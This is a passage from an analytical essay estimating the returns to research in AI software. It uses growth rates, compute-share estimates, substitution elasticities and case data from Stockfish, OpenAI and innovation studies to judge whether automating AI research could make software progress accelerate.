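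It isn't clear what a count of papers measures. Ho and Whitfill first describe it as a stand-in for the number of researchers, but in their technical appendix they use it for the combined input of labor and experiment compute. If a laboratory buys more chips and the same ten people finish twice as many experiments and publish twice as many papers, the measured research input doubles even though labor hasn't changed. A ratio based on papers may therefore include some of the growth in compute, though nobody knows how much.

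### The chess engine

Stockfish is the only software in the set with a detailed history. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of its playing strength into software efficiency. Doubling the computing time is known to add about 99 points on Elo, the standard chess rating scale, so they counted a software improvement of that size as a doubling of efficiency.

For research input, they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers test proposed changes to the engine. This number rose and fell over the years without closely following the engine's progress, so they could estimate λ and β separately. The estimates were 0.39 for λ, 0.48 for β and 0.83 for r. An r of 1 is just over one standard error higher, so the data do not exclude it.

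Dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4 instead of 0.83, because software efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. With an r of 0.83, growth of 23 percent in research input would support steady software growth of only about 19 percent a year. On this estimate, Stockfish was improving much faster than it could sustain, like the young field in the example above. If the same were true of AI software, 1.29 would be far too high, but nobody has a comparable record for AI to check.

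There is some evidence that the tests mattered. A model in which they have no effect fits the data significantly worse (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted both models to the first 80 percent of the data and used them to predict the rest, and the model that included the effect of testing did slightly better. They chose the cutoff so that the first part contained a large jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to the engine. Otherwise, the comparison would have depended mostly on which model happened to allow for sudden jumps.

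Cause and effect could also run the other way, since developers may submit more changes for testing when the engine looks ready for a big improvement. Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to correct for this.

The main problem for separating labor from compute, though, is that the input, the number of tests, depends on both. A developer has to think of a change, and computers have to try it. The number of tests per day can double because developers have twice as many ideas, or because there are twice as many computers and ideas no longer have to wait.

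So it is unclear which returns the 0.83 measures. If developers and computers grew at the same rate, the number of tests tracks total research input, and 0.83 is r in the full sense, the effect of doubling every input. The returns to labor at fixed compute would then be lower. If there were always more ideas than the computers could test, 0.83 is mostly the return to experiment compute and gives little information about the effect of extra developers. It estimates the returns to labor only if computers were plentiful and ideas were scarce.

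Counting tests also ignores their quality. If experienced developers learn to choose more promising changes, they make more progress per test, but the count doesn't include their better judgment as an input. This is a serious omission for a forecast about AI researchers, who might contribute mainly by choosing better experiments.

Epoch AI reasonably judges its Stockfish data to be the best, so it puts more weight on Stockfish than on the other areas, and it treats the result as weak evidence against a runaway loop. The Stockfish estimate of 0.83 uses a different research input from the estimates based on authors, so it is not a more accurate version of them, though Eth and Davidson list it alongside them as another estimate of the same quantity.

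### What the labor-only number measures

Counts of authors or staff are closer to labor than counts of tests are, but using them does not hold compute fixed.

OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a log rate of 1.3 and its staff at 0.85, so compute spending doubled about one and a half times for each doubling of staff. If we take these rates at face value, the labor-only estimate of 1.29 means that software became about 2.4 times as efficient each time the company both doubled its staff and nearly tripled its spending on compute.

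## Adding compute growth to the calculation

Forecasting software progress in a world with fixed compute instead requires estimating how much more efficient software would have become if OpenAI had doubled its staff without buying more chips. That calculation has to include experiment compute as a separate input.

A hypothetical bakery has hired more bakers and bought more ovens for testing recipes every year, and its recipes have steadily improved. It now plans to keep hiring but stop buying ovens. To predict how its recipes will improve, the owner has to work out how much progress came from a given expansion of bakers and ovens together, and then how much of that progress would remain if only the number of bakers grew. Skipping either step makes the plan look better than it is.

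### Deriving the correction

The simplest way to combine the two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists often use for labor and machinery:

E = K^ε · L^(1−ε)

E is research input, K is experiment compute and L is research labor. The exponent ε is the *compute share*, the percentage by which research input rises when experiment compute rises by 1 percent. If ε is 0.4, doubling compute alone multiplies research input by 2^0.4, or 1.32, and doubling labor alone multiplies it by 2^0.6, or 1.52. Doubling both multiplies it by exactly 2, because the exponents add up to 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption does not restrict the model, because the exponent λ in the Jones equation accounts for any case where doubling every input less than doubles the pace of progress.

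The growth rate of research input is then ε·g_K + (1−ε)·g_L, an average of the growth rates of compute and labor, weighted by their shares. In steady growth, r is still the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input:

r = g_A / (ε·g_K + (1−ε)·g_L)

If compute grew faster than labor, the denominator is larger than g_L, so r is smaller than the labor-only estimate. This r still measures the effect of doubling labor and compute together.

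Now suppose that compute stops growing and AI systems do all of the research. Labor rises in proportion to software efficiency, so L = c · A, while K stays the same. The Jones equation becomes

growth rate of A = θ · K^(ελ) · c^((1−ε)λ) · A^((1−ε)λ − β)

Without experiment compute, the exponent on A was λ − β. Now only the fraction 1 − ε of λ counts, because better software supplies more researchers but no more chips for their experiments. Progress accelerates if (1−ε)·λ is larger than β, or equivalently if

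(1−ε) · r > 1

The left side is the returns to labor at fixed compute. Putting in the formula for r gives the whole correction in one line:

returns to labor at fixed compute = (g_A / g_L) / (1 + [ε/(1−ε)] · (g_K / g_L))

The numerator of this fraction is the labor-only estimate, and the denominator is the factor by which that estimate is too high. The term ε/(1−ε) is the percentage increase in labor that contributes as much to research as a 1 percent increase in compute. It is 1 percent if ε is 0.5 and 2 percent if ε is two thirds.

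The labor-only estimate is too high even if compute grew no faster than staff. Cunningham and colleagues use rough figures in which software efficiency, research staff and experiment compute all triple each year. Any weighted average of two equal growth rates is that same rate, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, whatever the compute share ε. If compute then stops growing, the returns to labor are only 1 − ε, which is 0.6 if ε is 0.4. With equal growth, the labor-only estimate is therefore too high by a factor of 1/(1 − ε).

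An estimate based on a count of staff or authors needs the full correction, because the count leaves out compute. If the measure of research input includes compute, the denominator already accounts for compute growth, and the forecaster only has to multiply by 1 − ε. Ho and Whitfill do this when they divide their estimates from paper counts by three, but that correction is too small if the number of papers mostly reflects the number of people.

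Research spending could also serve as a combined measure. Cunningham and colleagues show that growth in total research spending, minus growth in input prices, equals the weighted average in the formula. But no existing price index suits AI research, where the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not.

### The result for language models

Ho and Whitfill supply a full set of numbers for OpenAI. Software efficiency grows at a log rate of 1.1, staff at 0.85 and compute at 1.3, and their central value for ε is 0.67, which they base on the share of research money that goes to compute. The estimate falls in two steps:

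- With labor as the only input, it is 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.29.
- With past compute growth in the denominator, r is 1.1 / (0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85) = 0.96.
- With compute fixed from now on, the returns to labor are 0.33 · 0.96 = 0.32.

The original estimate implied acceleration. After holding compute fixed and accounting for its past growth, the estimate implies that labor must double about three times to double software efficiency once. Most of the drop comes from holding compute fixed. Accounting for past compute growth lowers the estimate by only about a quarter.

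The correction also changes how quickly progress would speed up or slow down. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the same equation to show that each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β − (1−ε)λ) times as long as the one before, in the notation used here. With Forethought's λ of 0.6 and the labor-only estimate of 1.29, each doubling takes 9 percent less time than the last, but with the corrected numbers, each takes 35 percent more. If the first doubling took a month, five doublings would take about four months with the labor-only estimate and ten with the corrected numbers.

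The result depends heavily on ε. Ho and Whitfill published the growth rates and concluded that a compute share of two thirds puts their estimates below 1. The table applies the formula to the same growth rates with compute shares of 0.22, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.67, which cover most of the range that forecasters have used or that surveys of researchers imply.

| Compute share, ε | Returns to research, r | Returns to labor at fixed compute | Yearly software growth needed for returns to labor of 1 |
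|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labor only) | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.3 times |
| 0.16 (break-even) | 1.19 | 1.00 | 3.0 times |
| 0.22 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 3.4 times |
| 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.64 | 5.6 times |
| 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 8.6 times |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 | about 30 times |

At these growth rates, the returns to labor fall below 1 if the compute share is above about 0.16. That share is small, since multiplying experiment compute by ten with the same staff would raise research input by only about 45 percent.

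The last column shows how fast software efficiency would have to grow for progress to keep a constant pace once compute is fixed. Ho and Whitfill's rate of 1.1 is a factor of 3 a year, at the low end of recent estimates. If the true rate is 6 times a year, the central estimate from combining many tests, the break-even compute share rises from 0.16 to 0.42. At 10 times a year, the figure in the Epoch AI essay, it is 0.53. Someone who believes software has improved that fast can give compute half the credit and still expect acceleration. With a compute share of 0.67, breaking even would require software efficiency to have grown about thirtyfold a year, which is within the essay's 80 percent range but far above its central estimate.

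The growth rate of compute matters less. At a compute share of 0.67, the returns to labor are 0.54 instead of 0.32 if experiment compute grew only as fast as OpenAI's spending on research and development compute between 2024 and 2025, a log rate of 0.59. They are 0.27 if it grew at a log rate of 1.6, which allows for cheaper chips.

An estimate based on more recent data would also have to include the compute that runs AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues count it separately from experiment compute and cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If this compute averaged only 2 percent of research spending over those months, it added about 0.09 to the log growth of research input, compared with roughly 0.58 from staff and experiment compute at Ho and Whitfill's rates. Leaving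 it out would make the estimate of r too high.

### A calculation that went wrong

This correction is easy to get wrong. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt once attempted a similar calculation in an online discussion. He estimated that software efficiency had been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, say 3.5, and hardware by a factor of 4. He estimated that the research workforce was doubling each year, after allowing for a decline in average quality. He then reduced this factor from 2 to 1.6, because people working in parallel achieve less than the same people working faster. He used 0.4 for the compute share, based on guesses and a few polls about how much researchers would slow down with less compute.

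With those numbers, research input grew by a factor of 4^0.4 · 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3, in a year. Software efficiency grew by a factor of 3.5, which is 1.52 times as much. Greenblatt treated this 1.52 as a fixed multiplier and calculated that doubling labor, with compute unchanged, would multiply software efficiency by 1.52 · 2^0.6, or about 2.3. Since that is more than 2, he concluded that progress would accelerate.

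A commenter noticed that the multiplier depends on the period used to measure growth. The choice of a year is arbitrary. Over six months, the multiplier would be 1.23 and the final result 1.87, which is less than 2, so the same facts would imply that progress slows down. A ratio of growth rates doesn't have this problem, because a longer period raises the numerator and denominator in proportion.

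The commenter redid the calculation with log growth rates, which are 1.25 for software, 1.39 for hardware and 0.47 for labor. That gives

r = 1.25 / (0.4 · 1.39 + 0.6 · 0.47) = 1.5

and returns to labor at fixed compute of 0.6 · 1.5 = 0.9. If software efficiency grows 4 times a year instead of 3.5, the result is 0.99. The commenter's first version had put that second case at 1.05, until Greenblatt spotted an arithmetic slip. Greenblatt accepted that his own method was wrong and thought the new one was right, though he wasn't confident that he had fully checked it.

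Greenblatt did not accept 0.9 as the final answer, because the calculation assumes that doubling software efficiency is worth as much as making every AI researcher work twice as fast. A developer can also use more efficient training to get a smarter model, and he had come to think that this made the gain in labor closer to the square of the gain in efficiency. That would double the result to 1.8. But if better software only let a developer run more copies in parallel, his discount for parallel work would apply, and the result would be 0.63. The same growth rates and compute share are therefore consistent with returns to labor above or below 1, depending on how much research labor a software improvement is worth.

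### Why past growth does not reveal the compute share

Every row of the table fits the historical growth rates equally well. If compute and staff both grow at steady rates, so does any weighted average of them, and r can be chosen to make that average match the growth of software efficiency. A forecaster who believes ε is 0.1 gets an r of 1.23, and one who believes it is 0.67 gets 0.96. Both correctly predict that software efficiency tripled each year. They disagree only about what happens when compute stops growing. The first expects progress to accelerate, because an ε of 0.1 implies returns to labor of 1.11, and the second expects it to slow down.

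If the growth rates are right, r lies between 0.85, at a compute share of 1, and 1.29, at a compute share of 0. But the returns to labor at fixed compute could be anywhere from 0 to 1.29. The historical record is therefore much more informative about a future in which everything keeps growing than about one in which compute stops growing.

Not knowing the compute share is a more serious problem than being unable to separate λ from β. The test for acceleration needs only the ratio of λ to β, but it depends directly on the compute share.

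To separate the effects of compute and staff, a forecaster would need periods in which one grew without the other, for example because a large order of chips arrived during a hiring freeze. More years of data in which both grew together would not help. Comparing companies with different amounts of compute per researcher could also help in principle, but these companies learn from each other's work, so one with few chips may progress thanks to experiments run by a competitor with more.

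Information about the compute share therefore has to come from outside the growth rates. Ho and Whitfill took it from research budgets, assuming that companies divide their money sensibly between researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compares their progress. They admit that this would be expensive. Using AI systems in place of people would make it cheaper. It would be cheaper still to survey research managers, asking how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

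Suppose managers said that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 1.2 times as fast and doubling compute would make it 1.4 times as fast. Since 1.2 is about 2^0.26 and 1.4 is about 2^0.49, the exponents sum to 0.75, and compute's share is 0.49/0.75, or about 0.65. Their answer about doubling both would test the Cobb-Douglas form, which implies a speedup of 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68. A clearly higher answer would suggest that extra compute raises the value of extra researchers by more than the Cobb-Douglas form allows.

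### When the compute share itself changes

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that ε stays the same however much labor or compute there is, but accounting for past compute growth does not require this assumption. Cunningham and colleagues show that if doubling all the inputs doubles research input, then the growth rate of research input at any moment is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares at that moment. A forecaster therefore needs only the compute share during the years the data cover. If the share drifted, its average over those years can be used as an approximation.

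The forecast for fixed compute is more sensitive. If AI systems take over research, labor could grow a hundredfold or more while compute stays the same, a ratio of researchers to chips that no laboratory has ever had. What happens then depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The usual equation that lets σ vary is

E = [ε · K^ρ + (1−ε) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

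K and L are multiples of their current levels, so both start at 1, and ε is the current compute share. As σ approaches 1, the equation approaches the Cobb-Douglas form. The table shows what the equation implies if ε is 0.5 and only labor grows.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research input with 10 times the labor | Research input with 100 times the labor | Research input with unlimited labor | Labor's share with 100 times the labor |
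|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times | 1% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit | 91% |

When σ is 0.5, extra researchers soon achieve almost nothing because they are waiting for compute. When σ is 2, they can still make progress with the compute they have, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. All three rows start from the same point, and a small increase in labor would have almost the same effect in each, so data from a period when labor and compute grew together provide little evidence about which row is right.

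At any moment, the returns to labor at fixed compute are r times labor's current share. The formula (1−ε)·r is therefore correct at the start for any σ, but labor's share changes afterward unless σ is 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the long-run consequences.

If σ is above 1, labor's share rises toward 100 percent as AI researchers multiply, and progress eventually accelerates whenever r itself is above 1. With the growth rates for OpenAI, r is above 1 for any current compute share below about 0.56. But if ε starts at 0.5, r is only 1.02, so labor's share has to reach about 98 percent before progress starts to accelerate. With σ at 2, labor has to grow nearly 2,000-fold to get there. Until then, progress would be slowing down, and software might reach its physical limits first.

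If σ is below 1, labor's share falls toward zero. Adding AI researchers then can't raise research input above a fixed ceiling, so progress must eventually slow down however high r is. The only exception is a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

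The ceiling can be high, however. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. The equation above gives nearly the same figure, 32, if compute and labor start with equal shares and λ is 1. Under the same assumptions, a σ of 0.5 gives a maximum speedup of 2 times.

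The value of σ also determines how long acceleration could last. Suppose that r is 3 and the two shares start out equal, so the returns to labor are 1.5 and progress is accelerating. Acceleration stops when labor's share falls to one third, which happens once labor has doubled if σ is 0.5, but only after labor has grown 32-fold if σ is 0.83. Acceleration could therefore last a long time even if σ is slightly below 1.

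Forethought sets σ to exactly 1 and calls this an important assumption. The available data do not settle whether it is right, because Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the equation to the same companies and got opposite answers. Cunningham and colleagues think it may be possible to avoid the full equation by directly measuring how much research effort increases when AI systems improve. A company would have to repeat the measurement as its AI workforce grew, because a single result would not show whether labor's share was rising or falling.

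## How much of the credit belongs to compute

Forecasters have estimated the compute share from company budgets and from researchers' guesses about how they would manage with less compute. Other evidence comes from how companies respond when chips get cheaper and from how much compute particular inventions took. Commonly used values of ε range from about 0.2 to 0.75. All are above the break-even share of 0.16 implied by OpenAI's growth rates, but they lead to different conclusions about whether researchers or compute deserve most of the credit.

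### Company budgets

Ho and Whitfill's 0.67 is the midpoint of their guess that 59 to 75 percent of OpenAI's research money goes to compute. The lower figure matches press reports that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, since $1 billion is 59 percent of the $1.7 billion total.

Compute's share of the research budget can equal ε, its effect on research, if a company has balanced its spending. Balanced means that one more dollar would buy the same amount of research whether it went to compute or to researchers. If a dollar bought more research as compute, the company could do better by moving money from salaries to chips. Suppose such a balanced company spends $200 million a year on experiment compute and $100 million on researchers. Increasing compute by 1 percent costs $2 million and increasing staff by 1 percent costs $1 million, so the extra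 compute adds twice as much research as the extra staff. Since increasing both by 1 percent raises research input by 1 percent, compute accounts for two thirds of that increase, which is also its share of the budget.

In symbols, let p be the price of a unit of compute and w the wage of a researcher. Balanced spending means that (∂E/∂K)/p equals (∂E/∂L)/w, and it follows that

ε = pK / (pK + wL)

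The argument also assumes competitive markets, in which a company can buy as much compute or labor as it wants at the going price, but AI companies don't operate in such markets. If a company wants more chips than its suppliers will sell it, another dollar of compute would be worth more than another dollar of salary, and the budget share is lower than the true ε. Hiring can cause the opposite error. A new researcher takes up colleagues' time and may force the company to raise other people's pay, so the full cost is more than one salary. The company then stops hiring while researchers are still worth more than they earn, and the budget share is higher than ε. Volume discounts on chips also raise the budget share above ε, as does buying compute now to serve users or run AI researchers later.

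These errors could be large. A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. Those guesses imply an ε of 0.29, but by the commenter's own figures, compute accounted for 78 percent of spending. Either the guesses are badly off or Anthropic's split between researchers and compute doesn't reflect how much an extra dollar spent on each would add to output.

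It is also unclear which spending to count. Salaries leave out the stock that employees receive. If salary is only 40 percent of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume, OpenAI's $700 million in salaries corresponds to $1.75 billion in pay, and the compute share falls from 0.59 to 0.36. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, not $1 billion, even without final training runs. That gives a compute share of 0.72 with total pay and 0.87 with salaries alone. Some of the salaries also went to people who do no research, and excluding their pay would raise the share further.

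The share has probably changed, too, because OpenAI's compute spending grew faster than its staff. If pay per person stayed the same, Ho and Whitfill's growth rates and a compute share of 0.67 in 2024 imply a share of about 0.45 in 2022 and 0.76 in 2025. The average from 2022 to 2025 is about 0.6, so Ho and Whitfill's correction for past compute growth would hardly change. But a share that rises this fast fits poorly with the Cobb-Douglas form, which implies a constant share.

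### Researchers' judgments

Asking researchers avoids the assumptions about markets. Greenblatt's compute share of 0.4 comes from his guess that people working on AI capabilities would be about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, once they had adapted. A much lower share, about 0.22, comes from a poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland report in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. They asked AI safety researchers on Slack how fast their own research would go with a tenth of their compute. Only six people replied, with a median answer of 0.6 times their current speed and a range from 0.2 times to no change.

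Both figures come from the Jones equation with K^ε · L^(1−ε) as the research input. If staff and the current level of software stay the same, cutting compute tenfold changes the pace of progress by

10^(−λ·ε)

A slowdown of 2.5 times therefore means that λ·ε is log₁₀(2.5), or 0.40, and a drop to 0.6 times the current speed means that it is 0.22. Forecasters who use these values as the compute share, ε, are assuming that λ is 1. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is less than 1 and ε is larger than the value they use.

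Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 times the current speed for the leading companies, because they thought the six respondents did less compute-intensive work than researchers there. They describe this as speculation. They also report a Twitter poll with 185 responses, in which the median answer was that ten times as much compute would speed up research by 1.2 to 2 times, probably near the upper end of that range. A commenter on an essay by Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), guessed that a fivefold cut in compute would roughly halve the speed of progress.

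The table converts each answer into a compute share, first with no duplicated effort and then with Forethought's λ of 0.6.

| Who judged | Change in compute | Effect on speed | λ·ε, or ε if λ is 1 | ε if λ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six safety researchers | a tenth | 0.6 times | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| The same six | ten times | 1.18 times | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Twitter poll, 185 responses | ten times | 1.2 to 2 times | 0.08 to 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.50 |
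| Greenblatt | a tenth | 0.4 times | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Adjusted poll figure for leading companies | a tenth | 0.4 times | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Commenter | a fifth | about half | 0.43 | 0.72 |

If λ is 0.6, Greenblatt's guess gives almost the same ε as Ho and Whitfill's budget share, so much of the apparent disagreement between 0.4 and 0.67 could come from treating λ·ε as ε. The agreement among the last three rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because Greenblatt relied partly on polls and the commenter checked the guess against Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey numbers.

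How much to correct for duplicated work depends on where the duplication occurs. Greenblatt gave compute an exponent of 0.4 and labor an exponent of 0.6, but he measured labor by how fast people work. He converted headcount into speed by raising headcount to the power 0.7, so headcount has an exponent of 0.6 · 0.7, or 0.42, nearly the same as compute's. The two exponents add up to 0.82, which is λ. For a forecast that measures labor by headcount, his assumptions therefore imply a compute share of 0.40/0.82, or 0.49.

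Judgments about extra labor can also help separate λ from ε. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a 2024 survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. They expected AI progress to be about 5 times as fast (geometric mean). Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to get the effect on software progress, because they attribute about half of current AI progress to larger training runs. If 900 times the labor makes software progress 10 times as fast, labor's exponent, λ·(1−ε), is about 0.34. Combining this with compute's exponent of 0.40 gives a λ of 0.74 and an ε of 0.54. With the unadjusted compute exponent of 0.22, ε is 0.40. These are probably the best values available from researchers' judgments, but they combine answers from different people, and nobody has worked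 with 900 times the labor.

People may also misunderstand the questions. A researcher who loses 90 percent of their compute can still build on colleagues' results, but if the whole company loses 90 percent, those results also arrive more slowly. Answers about one's own work may therefore understate how much a company depends on compute. They could overstate it if people imagine the week after the cut rather than how they would work a year later.

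The Slack poll is also weak evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution. The six respondents thought that a tenth of the compute would hurt much more than ten times the compute would help. Under Cobb-Douglas, both answers should give the same exponent, but the cut gives 0.22 and the increase gives 0.07. If λ is 1, the two medians fit a σ of about 0.63 and a current compute share of about 0.12. The same pattern would appear if the respondents couldn't think of uses for ten times their usual budget, which may have been the case.

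Other judgments suggest that compute is a softer limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that going from the actual mix of staff to all-best staff would speed up research about 2.5 times with the same compute. That is more than the maximum speedup of 2 times from unlimited labor when σ is 0.5 and labor and compute start with equal shares. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck, but thought that AI labor could get much more insight from that compute through better experimental design and choice of projects.

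### How companies respond to cheaper chips

Economists have estimated σ for machinery and labor in fields such as manufacturing. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that compute and labor in AI research are probably easier to substitute for each other than machinery and labor are in those fields. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly, using data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024.

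Their method looks at how companies change the mix of chips and people as prices change. Suppose ovens become much cheaper while bakers' wages stay the same. A bakery that can easily use ovens in place of bakers will buy many more ovens per baker, and one that needs a baker for each oven will keep the ratio where it was. For a company that minimizes its costs, the equation with variable σ from the previous section implies

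ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, compute per researcher rises by about σ percent. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ as the slope of a line relating the log of compute per researcher to the log of the price of researchers relative to compute, with a separate constant for each company to allow for lasting differences between them.

Whitfill and Wu had to estimate much of their data. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. They took average pay from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps with job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. The weakest data are for research compute. They added up the training compute of each company's notable models in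 each year and assumed that research compute was always one third of the total, based on a press report of that ratio at OpenAI in 2024.

With compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make compute and labor easy to substitute for each other. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. They measured this by dividing research compute by training compute. If a company has 100 units of research compute and its main training run takes 10, it can run ten experiments at that scale. If its next model takes 100 units, it can run only one. (Researchers may be able to learn the same thing from a run a thousandth of the size, but this doesn't affect the estimate of σ if that fraction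 stays constant.) Chips became cheaper over these years, but training runs grew so fast that the cost of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. If people were a good substitute for experiments, companies should have shifted strongly toward people. The regression showed no sign of this and gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

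The table shows the two estimates under the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
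| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to predict companies' pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row addresses the possibility that a rise in researchers' productivity raised both their pay and their use of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but one is not. When they calculate compute prices differently, σ in the first version falls from above 1 to 0.89, which implies a high ceiling on progress instead of none. The estimate from 2020 onward is also less than one standard error above 1.

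The frontier version gives more consistent results, but it has a flaw that Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote. They set research compute to one third of training compute throughout, so every company in their data can run the same number of frontier experiments every year. The regression therefore estimates how companies adjust a quantity that never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio varied a lot.

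The same assumption weakens the first version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, any growth in training runs looks like a decision to use more compute per researcher. But companies trained larger models because they performed better, and would have done so even if compute could not replace researchers. The one-third ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 imply that other research and development used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but an error that grew or shrank as chips became cheaper would.

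Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. That is a good reason to distrust the first estimate, but it doesn't support the second, because both versions could be wrong. The data cover four companies whose chips, models and staff all followed strong trends, so we can't tell from the data whether σ is above or below 1.

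### How much compute particular inventions took

Another approach is to find out how much compute went into inventing individual improvements. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) did this for 36 pre-training innovations used in developing Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or the models they were built on. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper, including models for side experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

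Many of the 36 innovations took little computation to test. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight chips. One H100, a recent standard AI chip, running at full speed could do the same number in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to test because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

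Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under strict limits on compute. They could have developed about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. A separate limit, hardware no faster than eight H100s, would also have allowed about half. He concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

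This count doesn't establish that the compute share is low, although it suggests so at face value. If a limit of eight H100s cut a laboratory's compute by a factor of 1,000 and halved its rate of progress, λ·ε would be only 0.1. But the count can't be used to estimate that slowdown, because a laboratory with eight chips could have developed any one of the roughly 18 innovations but not all of them in the same amount of time. Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea still helps in larger models. If researchers try a hundred ideas for each one that works, the whole search can need a great deal of compute even when each test needs little.

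The count also gives every innovation the same weight, so half of the innovations might account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The innovations that would have survived the limit are probably disproportionately old. Among those that needed significant computation, the compute used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.1 a year. Computing power per dollar improved by a factor of only 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips don't explain all of the growth. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, and a limit of eight H100s would block far more than half of innovations.

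However, researchers' growing use of compute does not prove that they need more of it. Researchers with more chips run larger experiments because they can, and Barnett expects that if their compute were limited, they would run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner. He suggests interviewing researchers about how much compute goes into unpublished failures, and comparing the compute used to develop each innovation with the compute it saves. Both would make the data much more useful for estimating ε.

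Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, studied seven innovations. This is the XLab study that Josephson, who co-wrote it, describes in his essay. They called an innovation compute-dependent if it helps little or not at all in small models but a lot in large ones, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any size. They estimated each innovation's compute-equivalent gain from published results. This gain is how many times more compute a developer would need to do as well without the innovation. They also added five of the innovations to small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and trained each version for 50,000 steps.

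| Innovation | Authors' classification | Gain from published results | Gain in the 50-million model | Gain in the 110-million model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | dependent | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
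| Rotary position embeddings | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

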